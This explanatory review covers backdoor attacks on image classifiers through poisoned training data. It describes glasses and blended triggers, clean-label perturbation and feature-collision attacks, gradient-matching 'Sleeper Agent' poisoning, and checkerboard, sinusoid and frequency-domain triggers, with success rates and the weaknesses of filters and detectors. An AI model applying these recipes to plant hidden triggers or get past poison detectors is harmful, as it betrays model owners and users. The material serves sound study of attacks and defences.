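If the trigger is an ordinary pair of glasses, an innocent person wearing a similar pair might set off the backdoor. Chen and colleagues tested this with other glasses and, for the blended attacks, with other patterns. None of these wrong triggers gave a face the target label, even without the 85% threshold. The backdoor therefore didn't respond to just any glasses, but patterns they hadn't tested might still activate it. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) searched for such alternative patterns and found them for several attacks, including the blended one.

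### Real people wearing real glasses

Chen and colleagues ran a physical test with two ordinary pairs of glasses, black sunglasses and red-framed reading glasses. They photographed five friends from five angles in each pair, which gave 50 photographs. To test one person, they poisoned the training set with the 20 photographs of the other four wearing the same glasses, so the network never saw the test person's face during training.

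Chen and colleagues found that the attacker needed to mix real photographs of people wearing the glasses with digitally edited ones, so they added up to 180 faces with the glasses blended in at a ratio of 0.2. This attack is harder to carry out than the pasted version because the attacker has to find several people and photograph them. In BadNets, digital stickers in the training data had been enough for the single test with a real Post-it. Wenger and colleagues later found that pasted sunglasses and bandanas could replace real ones in the poisoned training data.

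The results varied widely from person to person. With the sunglasses, two people reached a 100% success rate with 40 poisoned images, 20 of them real and 20 edited. The other three stayed below 100% even with 200. As in the digital tests, the reading glasses were harder to use as a trigger, though everyone reached at least 20% after 80 poisoned images. There were only five test photographs per person for each pair of glasses, so 20% means that one photograph worked.

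Chen and colleagues consider this a serious threat because an attacker needs only one angle that works, which is reasonable if the system allows repeated attempts. Some of the successful photographs showed little more than the side of the glasses, so the backdoor didn't require a frontal view. Opaque glasses in the edited images raised the attack's success rate overall, but with 200 poisoned images the rate was still only 40% for one person in reading glasses.

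Some of the attacks may also have succeeded because the real poison and the test photographs came from the same small photo session, so the network could have learned something about the camera or background as well as the glasses. The 0% success rate with the wrong glasses counts against this, provided those glasses were also photographed in that session.

### A network that already knew faces

Chen and colleagues also looked at three possible defenses. Counting the images per person didn't help, because the counts already varied widely in the clean data. Removing the 5% of images furthest from the average training image caught none of the poisoned images from the single-photograph or blended-glasses attacks, probably because a photograph with slight noise is still an ordinary photograph, and faint glasses change only a small part of the face.

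The third defence was to start from a network trained on clean data. Chen and colleagues used VGG-Face, a 38-layer network already trained on 2.6 million images to recognise 2,622 celebrities. They kept the first 37 layers fixed and trained only a new last layer on the poisoned data, so the poison could change how the network used its existing features but not the features themselves.

How well this worked depended on the trigger. The single photograph still needed only five poisoned images. For the others, these were the results on the two networks with the same blend ratios:

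| Trigger | DeepID, trained from scratch | VGG-Face, only the last layer trained |
|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty, 0.05 in training and 0.2 at test | 95.70% with 230 images | 92.70% with 1,154 images |
| Random pattern, 0.2 in training and 0.5 at test | 97.43% with 115 images | 99.86% with 11 images |
| Medium purple sunglasses, opaque | about 90% with 57 images | 93.13% with 230 images |
| Medium purple sunglasses, 0.2 in training and opaque at test | over 90% with 57 images | 95.12% with 1,154 images |

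The Hello Kitty pattern needed several times as many poisoned images on the second network as on the first, while the random pattern needed about a tenth as many. Comparing the 11 images directly with the 1,154 would be misleading, because the random pattern was also blended in much more strongly, both in training and at test time. But each pattern's blend ratios were the same on both networks, so they can't explain why the Hello Kitty pattern became harder to use and the random pattern easier.

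The fixed layers offer an explanation. They compute features φ(x) from an image x, and the last layer gives each person a score that is a weighted sum of these features. If the trigger barely changes the features, so φ(T(x)) is almost equal to φ(x), no choice of weights can give a triggered face a very different score. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) proves the extreme case for a very small model, in which a fixed feature can't detect a trigger at right angles to it. If the trigger instead shifts the features of every face in a similar way, a few examples may be enough to tie that shift to the target label.

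On this account, the features of VGG-Face responded strongly to noise but only weakly to a faint cartoon or a pair of glasses. A good face recognition network has to identify people with and without glasses, so its training should teach it to ignore them. Noise over the whole image is probably much rarer in photographs of celebrities, so training would have done less to make the network ignore it. This is a guess, because Chen and colleagues didn't measure the features. Image size could also have played a part. VGG-Face takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, while DeepID takes images of 47 by 55. If the trigger was blended in before the picture was shrunk for DeepID, the shrinking would have averaged neighbouring pixels and weakened fine noise more than a large cartoon.

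The clean layers did not consistently protect against real glasses. For one person in reading glasses, the attack success rate reached 100% on VGG-Face with 20 poisoned images, although 200 had not been enough on DeepID. The fixed features evidently carried some information about the glasses or the photographs, even though nobody had trained them to detect the trigger.

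## Can a backdoor be planted without any wrong labels?

The faint patterns that Chen and colleagues used are hard to see, but the poisoned faces still have the wrong names. Turner and colleagues tested how easily wrong labels expose poisoned images. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images, then calculated its loss on every image in a CIFAR-10 training set of 50,000, of which 100 were BadNets-style poisoned images. A truck labelled "bird" gets a high loss because the classifier gives "bird" a low probability. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones, compared with an average of 0.6 in a random sample of 300.

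With so little training, the classifier made many mistakes. Most of the images at the top of the list were ordinary ones, and 80 of the 100 poisoned images were further down. But an owner doesn't need to find them all, because twenty mislabelled pictures with the same patch in the corner are enough to reveal both the attack and its trigger.

A person makes the filter's final decision, so an attacker can get past it with images whose labels look right, even if those images rank high on the list. Turner and colleagues checked this for the attacks described below and found no clearly mislabelled images among the 20 poisoned images with the highest loss.

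### Stamping only birds

The simplest way to avoid wrong labels is to stamp the patch only on images that already belong to the target class. This failed when Turner and colleagues tried it with each CIFAR-10 class as the target. Even with 1,250 stamped images, a quarter of the class, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes, whereas 75 images had been enough with wrong labels.

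The loss function helps explain the failure. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, L = −log pₜ, where pₜ is the probability the network gives to the label t. The derivative of this loss with respect to the network's score for t is −(1 − pₜ), so each image pushes that score up in proportion to 1 − pₜ. If the network already gives a stamped bird a 95% probability of being a bird, the push is 0.05. If it gives a stamped truck labelled "bird" a 1% probability of being a bird, the push is 0.99, about 20 times as strong. Because the network can already recognize the bird from its own features, training does little to make it use the patch.

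In *Narcissus*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) compared attacks with wrong and correct labels, using 25 poisoned CIFAR-10 images in each case. A patch succeeded 88.12% of the time with wrong labels and 2.60% with correct ones. For a blended pattern, the figures were 77.99% and 1.40%. Stamping correctly labelled images succeeded more than 90% of the time once about 70% of the target class carried the trigger. But accuracy on clean images of that class then fell from 94% to around 85%, while every other class stayed above 89%, so an owner who checked each class separately might notice. When Turner and colleagues poisoned the entire class, the network relied so completely on the trigger that it misclassified the whole class when the trigger was absent.

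### Making birds hard to recognise

Turner and colleagues used two methods to alter the bird images so that they are hard for a network to classify but still look like birds to a person.

The first uses a generative adversarial network, which contains a generator G that turns a list of numbers z, called a latent vector, into an image. Moving gradually from one latent vector to another turns one image smoothly into the other. To make a poisoned bird, the attacker:

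1. Trains the generator on two classes, such as birds and horses.
2. Takes a bird x₁ and a horse x₂, and searches for vectors z₁ and z₂ that make the generator reproduce them as closely as possible.
3. Generates the image G((1 − τ)z₁ + τz₂), where τ is the distance moved from the bird towards the horse.
4. Adds the trigger and keeps the label "bird".

At τ = 0 the result is the generator's copy of the bird, and at τ = 1 it is the copy of the horse. (The paper's main formula swaps the two weights, but its figures and an appendix measure τ from the original image, as here.) Turner and colleagues settled on τ = 0.2.

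The second method uses adversarial perturbations. The attacker takes a separate, already trained classifier with parameters θ and looks for a small change to the bird x that increases this classifier's loss as much as possible:

x_adv = argmax L(x′, y, θ) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The usual search method is projected gradient descent, used here to increase the loss instead of reducing it. The program calculates how each pixel affects the loss, changes the pixels slightly in the direction that increases it, and reduces the total change to ε whenever it exceeds that limit. Turner and colleagues repeated this for 100 steps. Their main limit was ε = 300, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so this allows a typical change of about 5 levels out of 255 in each.

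Adversarial examples normally fool a trained model, but here they make training images hard for a future model to classify. This works because a perturbation that fools one network often fools others. Turner and colleagues computed their perturbations on networks trained to resist adversarial examples, because fooling such a network tends to require changes that resemble real features of another class.

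Larger changes made both attacks stronger, but also made the labels less plausible. Turner and colleagues inspected images made at τ = 0.2 and ε = 300 themselves and found that every one still matched its label. With 75 poisoned images, the adversarial version exceeded a 50% success rate for half the classes, whereas stamping alone was ineffective with fewer than 300. The generator version was weaker. Neither version noticeably changed the network's overall accuracy unless the attacker poisoned the whole class.

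The attacker in these experiments could use the same data as the victim. Turner and colleagues also tried an attacker with a different type of network and different images of the same ten kinds of object, and a version that mixed the pixels of two images instead of using a generator. Both attacks were weaker but still much better than stamping alone.

### A trigger that survives cropping

A black and white patch on a bird still looks odd, even if the label is right. Turner and colleagues made the patch fainter by adding a fixed amount, the trigger strength, to the image's pixels where the pattern was white and subtracting it where the pattern was black. They tried strengths of 16, 32 and 64 on dog images. None worked with 75 poisoned images, but all three worked with 300.

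Because random cropping and mirroring defeated a patch in one corner, Turner and colleagues put a copy in every corner, flipped so that mirroring the image leaves the whole pattern unchanged. At least part of the pattern also stays visible after any crop.

Turner and colleagues suspect that augmentation strengthened this four-corner trigger because objects are harder to recognise when they appear in many positions, which makes the trigger more useful by comparison. They tested this only on the frog class, so the benefit may be larger or smaller for other classes.

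The full attack combined the perturbations, augmentation and a four-corner trigger with a strength of 16. It needed about 300 images, or 6% of the target class. As in the blending experiments, the attacker could use a stronger trigger at test time. When the faint trigger succeeded more than 20% of the time, the fully visible one succeeded almost always.

### Why hard images help

Turner and colleagues checked whether the network was relying on the trigger by poisoning 300 car images and tracking the loss on them throughout training. The loss was as low as on clean images, and often lower, when the trigger was present, but it stayed high to the end on the same images without the trigger. The network had learned to label these images correctly without learning to recognise the cars in them. The other classes showed the same pattern.

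Turner and colleagues also added random noise to dog images before stamping them. A little noise made the attack stronger, but a lot made it weaker, so the attack's strength doesn't depend only on how hard the image is to recognise. They explain that when nothing recognisable is left, the network can get the training image right with only a weak association between trigger and label, which isn't enough to override a clear picture of a truck at test time. This may also be why the generator version was weaker, since its images tend to be blurry.

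A simplified sum makes the argument clearer. Let e(x) be the evidence in an image for the target class minus the evidence for the strongest other class, and let w be the amount the trigger adds. The network chooses the target class when e(x) + w is above zero:

- On a clear bird, e(x) is already positive, so training can leave w at zero.
- On a bird buried in noise, e(x) is near zero and a small w is enough.
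- On an adversarially perturbed bird, e(x) is negative, so w has to grow until it outweighs the false evidence.
- On a truck at test time, e(x) is strongly negative, and the attack works only if training has made w large enough.

Real networks don't simply add up evidence like this, but the sum shows why the most effective poisoned images contain evidence against their own label. Mislabelled images of trucks contain a lot of this evidence. To the network, a perturbed image of a bird is also close to a mislabelled image, even though a person can see that the label is right.

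An experiment that changed only which images the attacker poisoned gives more direct support. In *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) first trained a model and counted how often its answer for each image switched from right to wrong. They then stamped a patch on 500 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, without any perturbation. The attack succeeded 37.24% of the time with randomly chosen images and 71.74% with the images that had switched most often. It reached 82.13% when they also favoured images that the model had confused with many different classes. That last improvement fits the sum above, because a trigger that has only had to outweigh evidence for cats may not be strong enough to outweigh evidence for trucks.

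### Keeping the trigger out of the training data

A label-consistent image still contains the trigger, so someone who notices it knows what to look for. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, removed it from the training data altogether. Suppose the attacker wants water bottles with a patch to pass for hippopotamuses, and the victim plans to reuse a pretrained network with fixed features f. The attacker takes a picture u of a hippopotamus and a picture s̃ of a bottle with the patch, and looks for an image z that solves

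minimise ‖f(z) − f(s̃)‖², with no colour value in z more than 16 levels away from u

The result looks like a hippopotamus but has nearly the same features as a patched bottle, which is called a feature collision. The victim correctly labels it "hippopotamus" and trains a new last layer that puts such features on the hippopotamus side of the boundary. Patched bottles then tend to land on that side too, although the network never saw the patch in training. To make the attack work on new bottles and with the patch anywhere in the image, Saha and colleagues optimised many poisoned images together. They repeatedly drew new source images and patch positions, and matched each poisoned image to a patched source with similar features.

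They tested this on ten pairs of ImageNet classes, adding 100 poisoned images to 800 clean ones of the target class. The patch covered less than 2% of the picture. Accuracy on patched source images fell from 98.7% with a clean model to 43.7% with the poisoned one, while accuracy on clean images stayed at 98.2%. The BadNets method, with visible patches and wrong labels, reduced accuracy on patched images to 42.4%, so hiding the trigger barely weakened the attack in this setting.

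However, the setting favoured the attacker, who knew the exact feature extractor, and the victim didn't change it. In a variant where the poisoned images targeted an earlier layer, retraining three layers instead of one weakened the attack, raising accuracy on patched images from 50.4% to 64.6%. The classifier also had only two classes. With 20 classes and 400 poisoned images, the attack succeeded 69.3% of the time when the trigger had to work on images from one chosen class, but only 30.7% when it had to work on every class.

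If the victim trains a network from scratch, there are no fixed features to collide with, and this method fails. Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, matched gradients instead. Let g₁ be the change in parameters that the poisoned images would cause, and g₂ the change that would teach the network to give patched source images the target label. The attacker adjusts the poisoned images to minimise

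1 − (g₁ · g₂) / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖)

This is zero when the two changes point in the same direction. Training on the correctly labelled images then changes the network in roughly the same way as training on mislabelled, stamped images would. Because the network keeps changing during training, Souri and colleagues retrained their own copy several times while making the poison. They also selected the target-class images with the largest gradients, which are generally the ones that are hard for a network to classify.

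On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 24.71% with 50 poisoned images, 49.76% with 100 and 85.27% with 500. The attacker can work without knowing the victim's network, but must train a substitute on data from all the classes. The trigger can be any patch, but it works on only one source class.

Software can sometimes detect poisoned images that people miss. Zhao and Lao (2023), in *UltraClean*, describe a filter that removes noise from each training image and checks how much the network's output changes. It can catch both label-consistent and hidden-trigger poison, while two widely used filters they tested worked only on wrongly labelled images.

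### Choosing a trigger that is easy to learn

The attacks so far start with an arbitrary trigger and alter or select images to make the network learn it. Zeng and colleagues instead designed the trigger to suit the target class. They searched for one faint pattern δ that makes every target-class image x look even more typical of its class t:

δ* = argmin Σ L(x + δ, t, θ), with no colour value in δ larger than 16

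This lowers the loss on the poisoned images, so it is almost the reverse of the perturbation that Turner and colleagues used. A network can therefore learn a clean-label backdoor from easy images, not just hard ones, if it readily treats the trigger pattern as a sign of the class.

To find the pattern, Zeng and colleagues trained a substitute network on public images of other things and then briefly on the target class. For CIFAR-10, they used public images from Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. The attacker needs no images from the victim's other classes. With 25 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, 0.5% of the target class, the attack succeeded 97.36% of the time when they tripled the trigger strength at test time. The success rate was 99.89% with three poisoned images on a set of celebrity faces, and 85.81% with 50 on Tiny-ImageNet.

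In exchange, the attacker can't choose what the trigger looks like. A pattern that pushes any image towards one class might also fool an unpoisoned model. Zeng and colleagues list a success rate of only 0.44% for a clean CIFAR-10 model, which suggests that the attack succeeds mostly because of the poisoning.

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, the 2025 survey, still describes clean-label attacks as typically needing elaborate optimisation, detailed knowledge of the victim's model or substitute data. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, needed none of these. They looked for the pattern that stands out most from the ways in which natural images differ from each other. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so they looked for the pattern g, with values between −1 and 1, that makes neighbours as different as possible. Leaving out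 constants, it maximises

Σ (gᵢ − gⱼ)² over all pairs of horizontal or vertical neighbours, plus a small multiple of Σ gᵢ²

The sum is largest when every pixel has the opposite sign to its neighbours, which gives a checkerboard. The attacker adds 10 levels to every other pixel and subtracts 10 from the rest, without first training a model or looking at any data.

This trigger succeeded 95.72% of the time with 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and 74.41% of the time with one. It succeeded at most 5.2% of the time on networks trained without poison, so the trigger alone doesn't explain the high success rates. Success also depended heavily on the exact pattern. At the same strength and with 20 poisoned images, random noise succeeded 0.64% of the time and a checkerboard of 2 by 2 pixel blocks succeeded 33.93% of the time.

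The attack was less effective on other models and datasets. With 20 poisoned images, its success rates were 36% and 50% on two transformers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it needed a stronger trigger and 520 poisoned images, 40% of the target class, to reach 84%. A strong enough blur also cut the success rate on CIFAR-10 to nearly zero, because the pattern alternates at every pixel.

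### Poisoning generated images

People with few training images sometimes use an image generator to produce more. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, studied an attacker who poisons these extra images. They found that existing clean-label triggers mostly became less effective when added to generated images. The average success rate of COMBAT, which trains a second network to produce its triggers, fell from 22.70% to 7.86% across six data sets.

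Their own trigger acts inside the generator, Stable Diffusion, which starts from a noisy latent representation of an image and removes the noise step by step. Partway through, the attacker replaces the latent z with (1 + w)z + b, using the same w and b for every poisoned image. The generator then finishes the picture, which smooths over visible traces of the change. To choose w and b, the attacker needs the victim's original images and a substitute classifier, which can have a different architecture from the victim's network.

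Poisoning 20% of the target class, including both original and generated images, gave an average success rate of 71.74%. The rate ranged from 98.27% on a small version of CIFAR-10 to 39.91% on a dataset of 196 kinds of car. In these tests, the substitute had the same architecture as the victim's network. When the victim's network had one of three other architectures, the success rate was above 70% in eight of nine tests and 50% in the ninth. Twenty people who had learned what triggers look like tried to pick the poisoned picture out of five and did no better than chance.

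Xiang and colleagues explain the failure of the older triggers in similar terms to Turner and colleagues. After the trigger is added, a clean model is more confident about the true class of a generated picture than of an original one, so the network has less need to learn the trigger. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, this confidence was 0.33 for original pictures and 0.45 for generated ones. But confidence can't be the whole explanation, because on photographs of pets it was nearly the same for both (0.29 and 0.30), yet the success rates of Narcissus and COMBAT still fell by about two thirds or more.

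### How few images are enough?

The table compares the attacks on standard CIFAR-10, all with networks trained from scratch. The last column lists what the attacker needs besides some images of the target class.

| Attack | Poisoned images | Reported attack success rate | Extra knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues, adversarial perturbation | 75 | over 50% for half the classes | classifier trained on the same or similar classes |
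| Souri and colleagues | 500 | 85.27%, from one source class | substitute trained on all classes |
| Wu, Sun and colleagues, patch on hard images | 500 | 82.13% | model trained on all classes |
| Zeng and colleagues | 25 | 97.36%, with a stronger trigger at test | related public images |
| Yang and colleagues | 20 | 95.72% | none |

The newer attacks appear to need far fewer images and less knowledge, but each figure comes from the team that designed the attack. When Yang and colleagues ran the older attacks with 20 images, the label-consistent attack succeeded 0.57% of the time and Narcissus 0.53%. Both rates stayed below 1% when they made the trigger 1.5 times as strong at test time. Zeng and colleagues had tested Narcissus with a stronger trigger in training and tripled it at test time, which may partly explain their higher success rate. But when Yang and colleagues ran both attacks with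 500 images and the published settings, the label-consistent attack reached 23.12% and Narcissus reached 50.1%, about half of what Zeng and colleagues had reported with a twentieth as many images.

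## Can a weak wave added to the whole image serve as a trigger?

In 2019, Barni and colleagues used a simpler predecessor of the checkerboard that Yang and colleagues derived in 2026. They added the same faint signal to images of the target class and left the labels unchanged. Their attacker doesn't know the network, train a substitute or perturb the images before adding the signal. At test time, the attacker adds the signal to an image of any other class.

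The two main signals were a ramp, which gets steadily brighter from left to right, and a horizontal sine wave:

ramp: v(i, j) = j × s / m

sinusoid: v(i, j) = s × sin(2π j f / m)

Here i is the row, j the column, m the number of columns, s the trigger strength and f the number of waves that fit across the image. Neither formula uses i, so every row gets the same values and the sinusoid looks like vertical stripes. These are the amounts added in the first eight columns of a 32-pixel-wide image when s = 20 and f = 6:

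| Column j | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Sinusoid | 18.5 | 14.1 | −7.7 | −20.0 | −7.7 | 14.1 | 18.5 | 0.0 |

A pixel in column 4 with the value 100 becomes 102.5 with the ramp and 80 with the sinusoid. The ramp adds 20 only at the right edge.

### A sufficient sign, but not a necessary one

Barni and colleagues set two conditions for the signal. The network must be able to detect it with the kind of features it already uses for ordinary images, and the signal must become a sufficient but not a necessary sign of the target class. Suppose the target is the digit 3 and the attacker adds the ramp to a share p of the threes. In the training data,

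P(label is 3, given the ramp) = 1

P(ramp, given the label is 3) = p

Every image with the ramp is a three, so the ramp perfectly predicts the class whatever share p of the threes the attacker poisons. But if p is very low, the network can get nearly all the threes right from their shape, and using the ramp would add little accuracy. If p is 1, every three also has the ramp, and the network can classify threes without using their shape, much as happened when Turner and colleagues poisoned a whole class. The attacker needs a share between these extremes, and the rule doesn't give its value in advance.

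The condition about features explains the choice of signals. Most of an MNIST image is a uniform dark background. With s = 30, the ramp brightens that background by about 1 level at the left edge and 30 at the right. A person hardly notices this, but it changes hundreds of pixels that are otherwise always dark. Photographs of traffic signs already contain shadows, shading and texture, and a ramp that adds about one level per column is hard to distinguish from them. Barni and colleagues tried the ramp on traffic signs and found that the network had trouble detecting it, though they give no figures. The sinusoid stands out more because it changes by up to 22 levels from one pixel to the next at s = 20.

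### Digits

The digit classifier had four convolutional layers and was about 99% accurate without an attack. The training strength was 30. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent for four target digits:

| Target digit | 20% of class poisoned, test strength 30 | 40% poisoned, test strength 30 | 20% poisoned, test strength 80 | 40% poisoned, test strength 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77 | 85 | 93 | 97 |
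| 4 | 23 | 69 | 44 | 92 |
| 7 | 28 | 70 | 55 | 90 |
| 9 | 67 | 91 | 89 | 99 |

Clean accuracy stayed above 97%, even with 40% of the class poisoned. Below 20%, the attack quickly became weaker.

The attack's success rate depended heavily on the target digit. For the digit 4, it rose from 23% to 69% as the poisoned share doubled, with most of the increase between 20% and 30% poisoning. For the digit 2, it fell from 77% to 71% over that same range, then rose to 85%. Barni and colleagues report one figure per setting, so a difference of a few points may be due to chance in a training run.

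A stronger ramp at test time made the attack more successful for every target. At strength 80, however, the right edge of a black background reaches almost a third of full brightness, so only the training images remain hard to tell from clean ones.

One network can also learn two such triggers. In another test, the ramp was the trigger for the digit 5, and a triangle signal, which rises to the middle of the image and then falls, was the trigger for the digit 9. The network sometimes confused the two, possibly because they are identical in the left half of the image.

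### Traffic signs

For traffic signs, Barni and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on 16 of the GTSRB classes, with about 1,000 training images each. They added the sinusoid at strength 20 to 20% of the target class's training images. Across the test-time strengths they tried, the attack succeeded 73% to 83% of the time for one speed limit sign, but 26% to 78% of the time for a danger sign. In many cases, the wave had to be rather strong at test time, and poisoning more of the class hardly helped.

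These averages cover only the seven of fifteen source classes where the attack worked best. The highest average was 93%, for a prohibition sign. If the attack had never worked on the other eight classes, the average over all fifteen would be 7 × 93 / 15, or about 43%, so the true average is between 43% and 93%.

When the target was the 50 km/h sign, the other speed limit signs were generally the easiest to attack. This suggests that the wave added some evidence for the target class, but often too little to change the prediction for a sign that looked very different.

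The network could also distinguish waves by their spacing. With six waves across the image for one target and three for another, the success rates at test strength 40 were 80% and 56%, again for the seven best classes.

### Why did the wave work where a patch failed?

These results seem to conflict with those of Turner and colleagues, whose correctly labelled patch mostly failed on CIFAR-10, even with a quarter of the target class poisoned. Dark backgrounds make MNIST easier, but the sinusoid also works on CIFAR-10. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) reports a 98.08% success rate and 94.69% clean accuracy with half the target class poisoned by a sinusoid of strength 40. When Yang and colleagues poisoned 500 images, 10% of the class, using the attack's published settings, it succeeded 92.5% of the time. The patch mostly failed with a larger share poisoned, so neither the dataset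 nor the amount of poison can fully explain the conflict.

Test-time strength can't explain it either, because *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* used the same strength in training and testing. Augmentation probably harms the wave less than a patch, because cropping or mirroring shifts the stripes sideways without changing their spacing. But the patch had already failed before Turner and colleagues added cropping and mirroring.

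This leaves the area the trigger covers as the most likely cause. A patch of 3 by 3 pixels covers 9 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, while the wave covers nearly all of them. The wave is also a larger change than it looks. If each pixel in the patch changes by about 127 levels, the squared changes add up to roughly 145,000 per colour channel. A sine wave of strength s has an average squared value of s²/2, which adds up to about 205,000 at strength 20 and 819,000 at strength 40. A strong wave may also make the object harder to recognise, making the network rely more on the trigger, as with the perturbed birds.

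This explanation is an inference. The networks and training programs also differed, and none of these experiments compared a patch and a wave of the same total size while holding everything else fixed.

The wave loses its advantage when the attacker can change only a few images by a small amount. With 20 images and no pixel changed by more than 10 levels, Yang and colleagues measured a success rate of 0.36% for the sine wave. Vertical stripes one pixel wide, which run in the same direction but alternate much faster, reached 84.01%, and horizontal ones reached 58.44%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because at the same maximum change the stripes have twice the average squared change of a sine wave. But a checkerboard of 2 by 2 blocks has the same squared change as the stripes and did worse than either kind, so the spacing matters too.

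Later papers also poison very different amounts of data for what they call the same attack. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021) added the sinusoid to 80% of the target class, eight times the share in the test with 500 images. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025) compared the sinusoid with the label-consistent trigger in active learning, where the model picks the images that people should label next. The sinusoid worked for more target classes than the label-consistent trigger, which did not exceed 30% success for more than half of the classes.

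### Triggers as frequencies

The spacing of a pattern is easier to study if we write the image as a sum of waves. The discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses, calculates how much of each wave an N by N image g contains:

D(k₁, k₂) = w(k₁) w(k₂) Σ g(x, y) cos[π(x + ½)k₁ / N] cos[π(y + ½)k₂ / N]

The sum runs over all pixels, and the w terms are scaling constants. Low values of k₁ and k₂ represent slow changes across the image, and high values fine detail. In a 32-pixel-wide image, both run from 0 to 31. The ramp lies almost entirely at the lowest values, the six-wave sinusoid around (12, 0), and the pixel checkerboard close to (31, 31).

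Low frequencies dominate in photographs because colours mostly change gradually. In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) examined eight triggers, including the BadNets patch and the blended Hello Kitty, and found unusually strong high frequencies with all of them. A patch adds high frequencies through its sharp edges, and blending two unrelated pictures adds them by making neighbouring pixels less alike. Image generators leave high-frequency traces when they enlarge a small internal representation into a full picture.

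They then trained a detector on the transforms of clean images and of images they had altered with rectangles, noise, shadows or a faint second picture. The training data contained no real triggers, but the detector caught 98.5% of triggered images on average. On CIFAR-10, it caught 90.5% of the images with the BadNets patch, compared with 1.4% for a detector that used the pixels directly.

Judging from the accuracy figures, the detection method also flagged about 2% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 12% of clean traffic signs. Half the images in these tests carried a trigger, but in a training set with 1% poison, even a 2% false alarm rate would flag more clean images than poisoned ones. An owner with plenty of data could discard every flagged image. But when Zeng, Park and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 detector on traffic signs, it flagged more than 60% of the clean ones. Tuning it with 100 clean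 signs reduced this to about 17%, but it then caught only 46% of the images with the blended Hello Kitty.

They didn't test the ramp or the sinusoid, and neither has much energy at high frequencies, so the detector might well miss them. Zhao and Lao note that the detector doesn't work against clean-label attacks. A faint signal can be hard to find even if all of it is at high frequencies. Yang and colleagues tested their checkerboard on CIFAR-10 against FREAK, a detector designed for high-frequency triggers. FREAK caught 49% of the triggered images and falsely flagged 14% of the clean ones.

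Blurring an arbitrary pattern to remove its high frequencies isn't enough to make an effective trigger. When Zeng, Park and colleagues used blurred random patches and photographs as triggers on CIFAR-10, the average success rate was 75.54%, and clean accuracy fell from 85.50% to 76.29%. They got better results by searching for a smooth pattern. The search repeatedly calculated which change would move images towards the target label on a trained network, blurred that change, and added it to the trigger. With a poison rate of 10%, this trigger succeeded 97.25% of the time, and clean accuracy was 84.54%. Ordinary images vary most at low frequencies, so a random smooth pattern is probably hard for a network to distinguish from natural shading, as the ramp was on traffic signs.

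### Choosing the frequency directly

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*, designed the trigger in the transformed image:

1. Separate the brightness of the image from its two colour channels, because people notice changes in colour less.
2. Apply the cosine transform to the colour channels in blocks of 32 by 32 pixels.
3. Add a fixed amount to the values at (15, 15) and (31, 31).
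4. Reverse the transforms to get an ordinary image back.

As they point out, this amounts to adding a fixed pattern to the pixels, so the attack is closely related to the sinusoid. It differs in using two finer waves and putting them in the colours. It is also much fainter. Their distortion figures for CIFAR-10 imply a typical change of about 2 levels per colour value, compared with 14 for the sinusoid.

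When 5% of the training set was poisoned and given wrong labels, the attack succeeded 98.78% of the time on average across five datasets. Moving the trigger to other frequencies on CIFAR-10 gave success rates of 99.94% at (28, 28), 90.36% at (12, 12), 13.72% at (8, 8) and 70.85% at (4, 4). High frequencies worked best, but the success rate didn't fall steadily as the frequency decreased.

For the attack to work with correct labels, Wang and colleagues had to strengthen the trigger and perturb the images first, as Turner and colleagues had done. The success rate was then 97.69%, and clean accuracy fell by about two points. Used alone, the wave at (31, 31) had a success rate of 94.89%, compared with only 53.33% for the one at (15, 15).

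Other attacks choose the frequencies differently. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) alters the ones the model is most sensitive to. *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024) searches for both the frequencies and the size of the changes, and penalises traces in both the spectrum and the pixels. *3S-Attack* (2025) also tries to make the trigger hard to detect in the features the network computes.

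*FreqDoor* (2026) extends the idea to models that process images and text together. It uses a Fourier transform, which gives each wave an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The attacker mixes the amplitudes of another picture into selected frequencies and leaves the phases unchanged, which preserves the look of the original. During fine-tuning, the model trains on these images paired with the attacker's chosen response.

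### Blur and compression

Blurring weakens a finely spaced trigger more than a widely spaced one. One simple blur replaces each pixel with half its own value plus a quarter of each horizontal neighbour's. In column 4, it turns the sinusoid's −20 into −13.8, so most of the wave remains. In the checkerboard, every +10 has a −10 on either side, so the blur reduces it to zero.

Removing high frequencies can therefore be very effective against a fine pattern. When Yang and colleagues deleted the 16 highest of the 1,024 frequency values in each CIFAR-10 colour channel, the checkerboard's success rate fell from 95.72% to 1.18% without lowering clean accuracy. JPEG compression at quality 85 reduced the success rate to 0.64%. But an attacker who expects this can use a coarser pattern. With the 2 by 2 checkerboard and 100 poisoned images, the success rate after the same deletion was 51.54%, and it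 rose to 97.76% when the trigger was twice as strong at test time.

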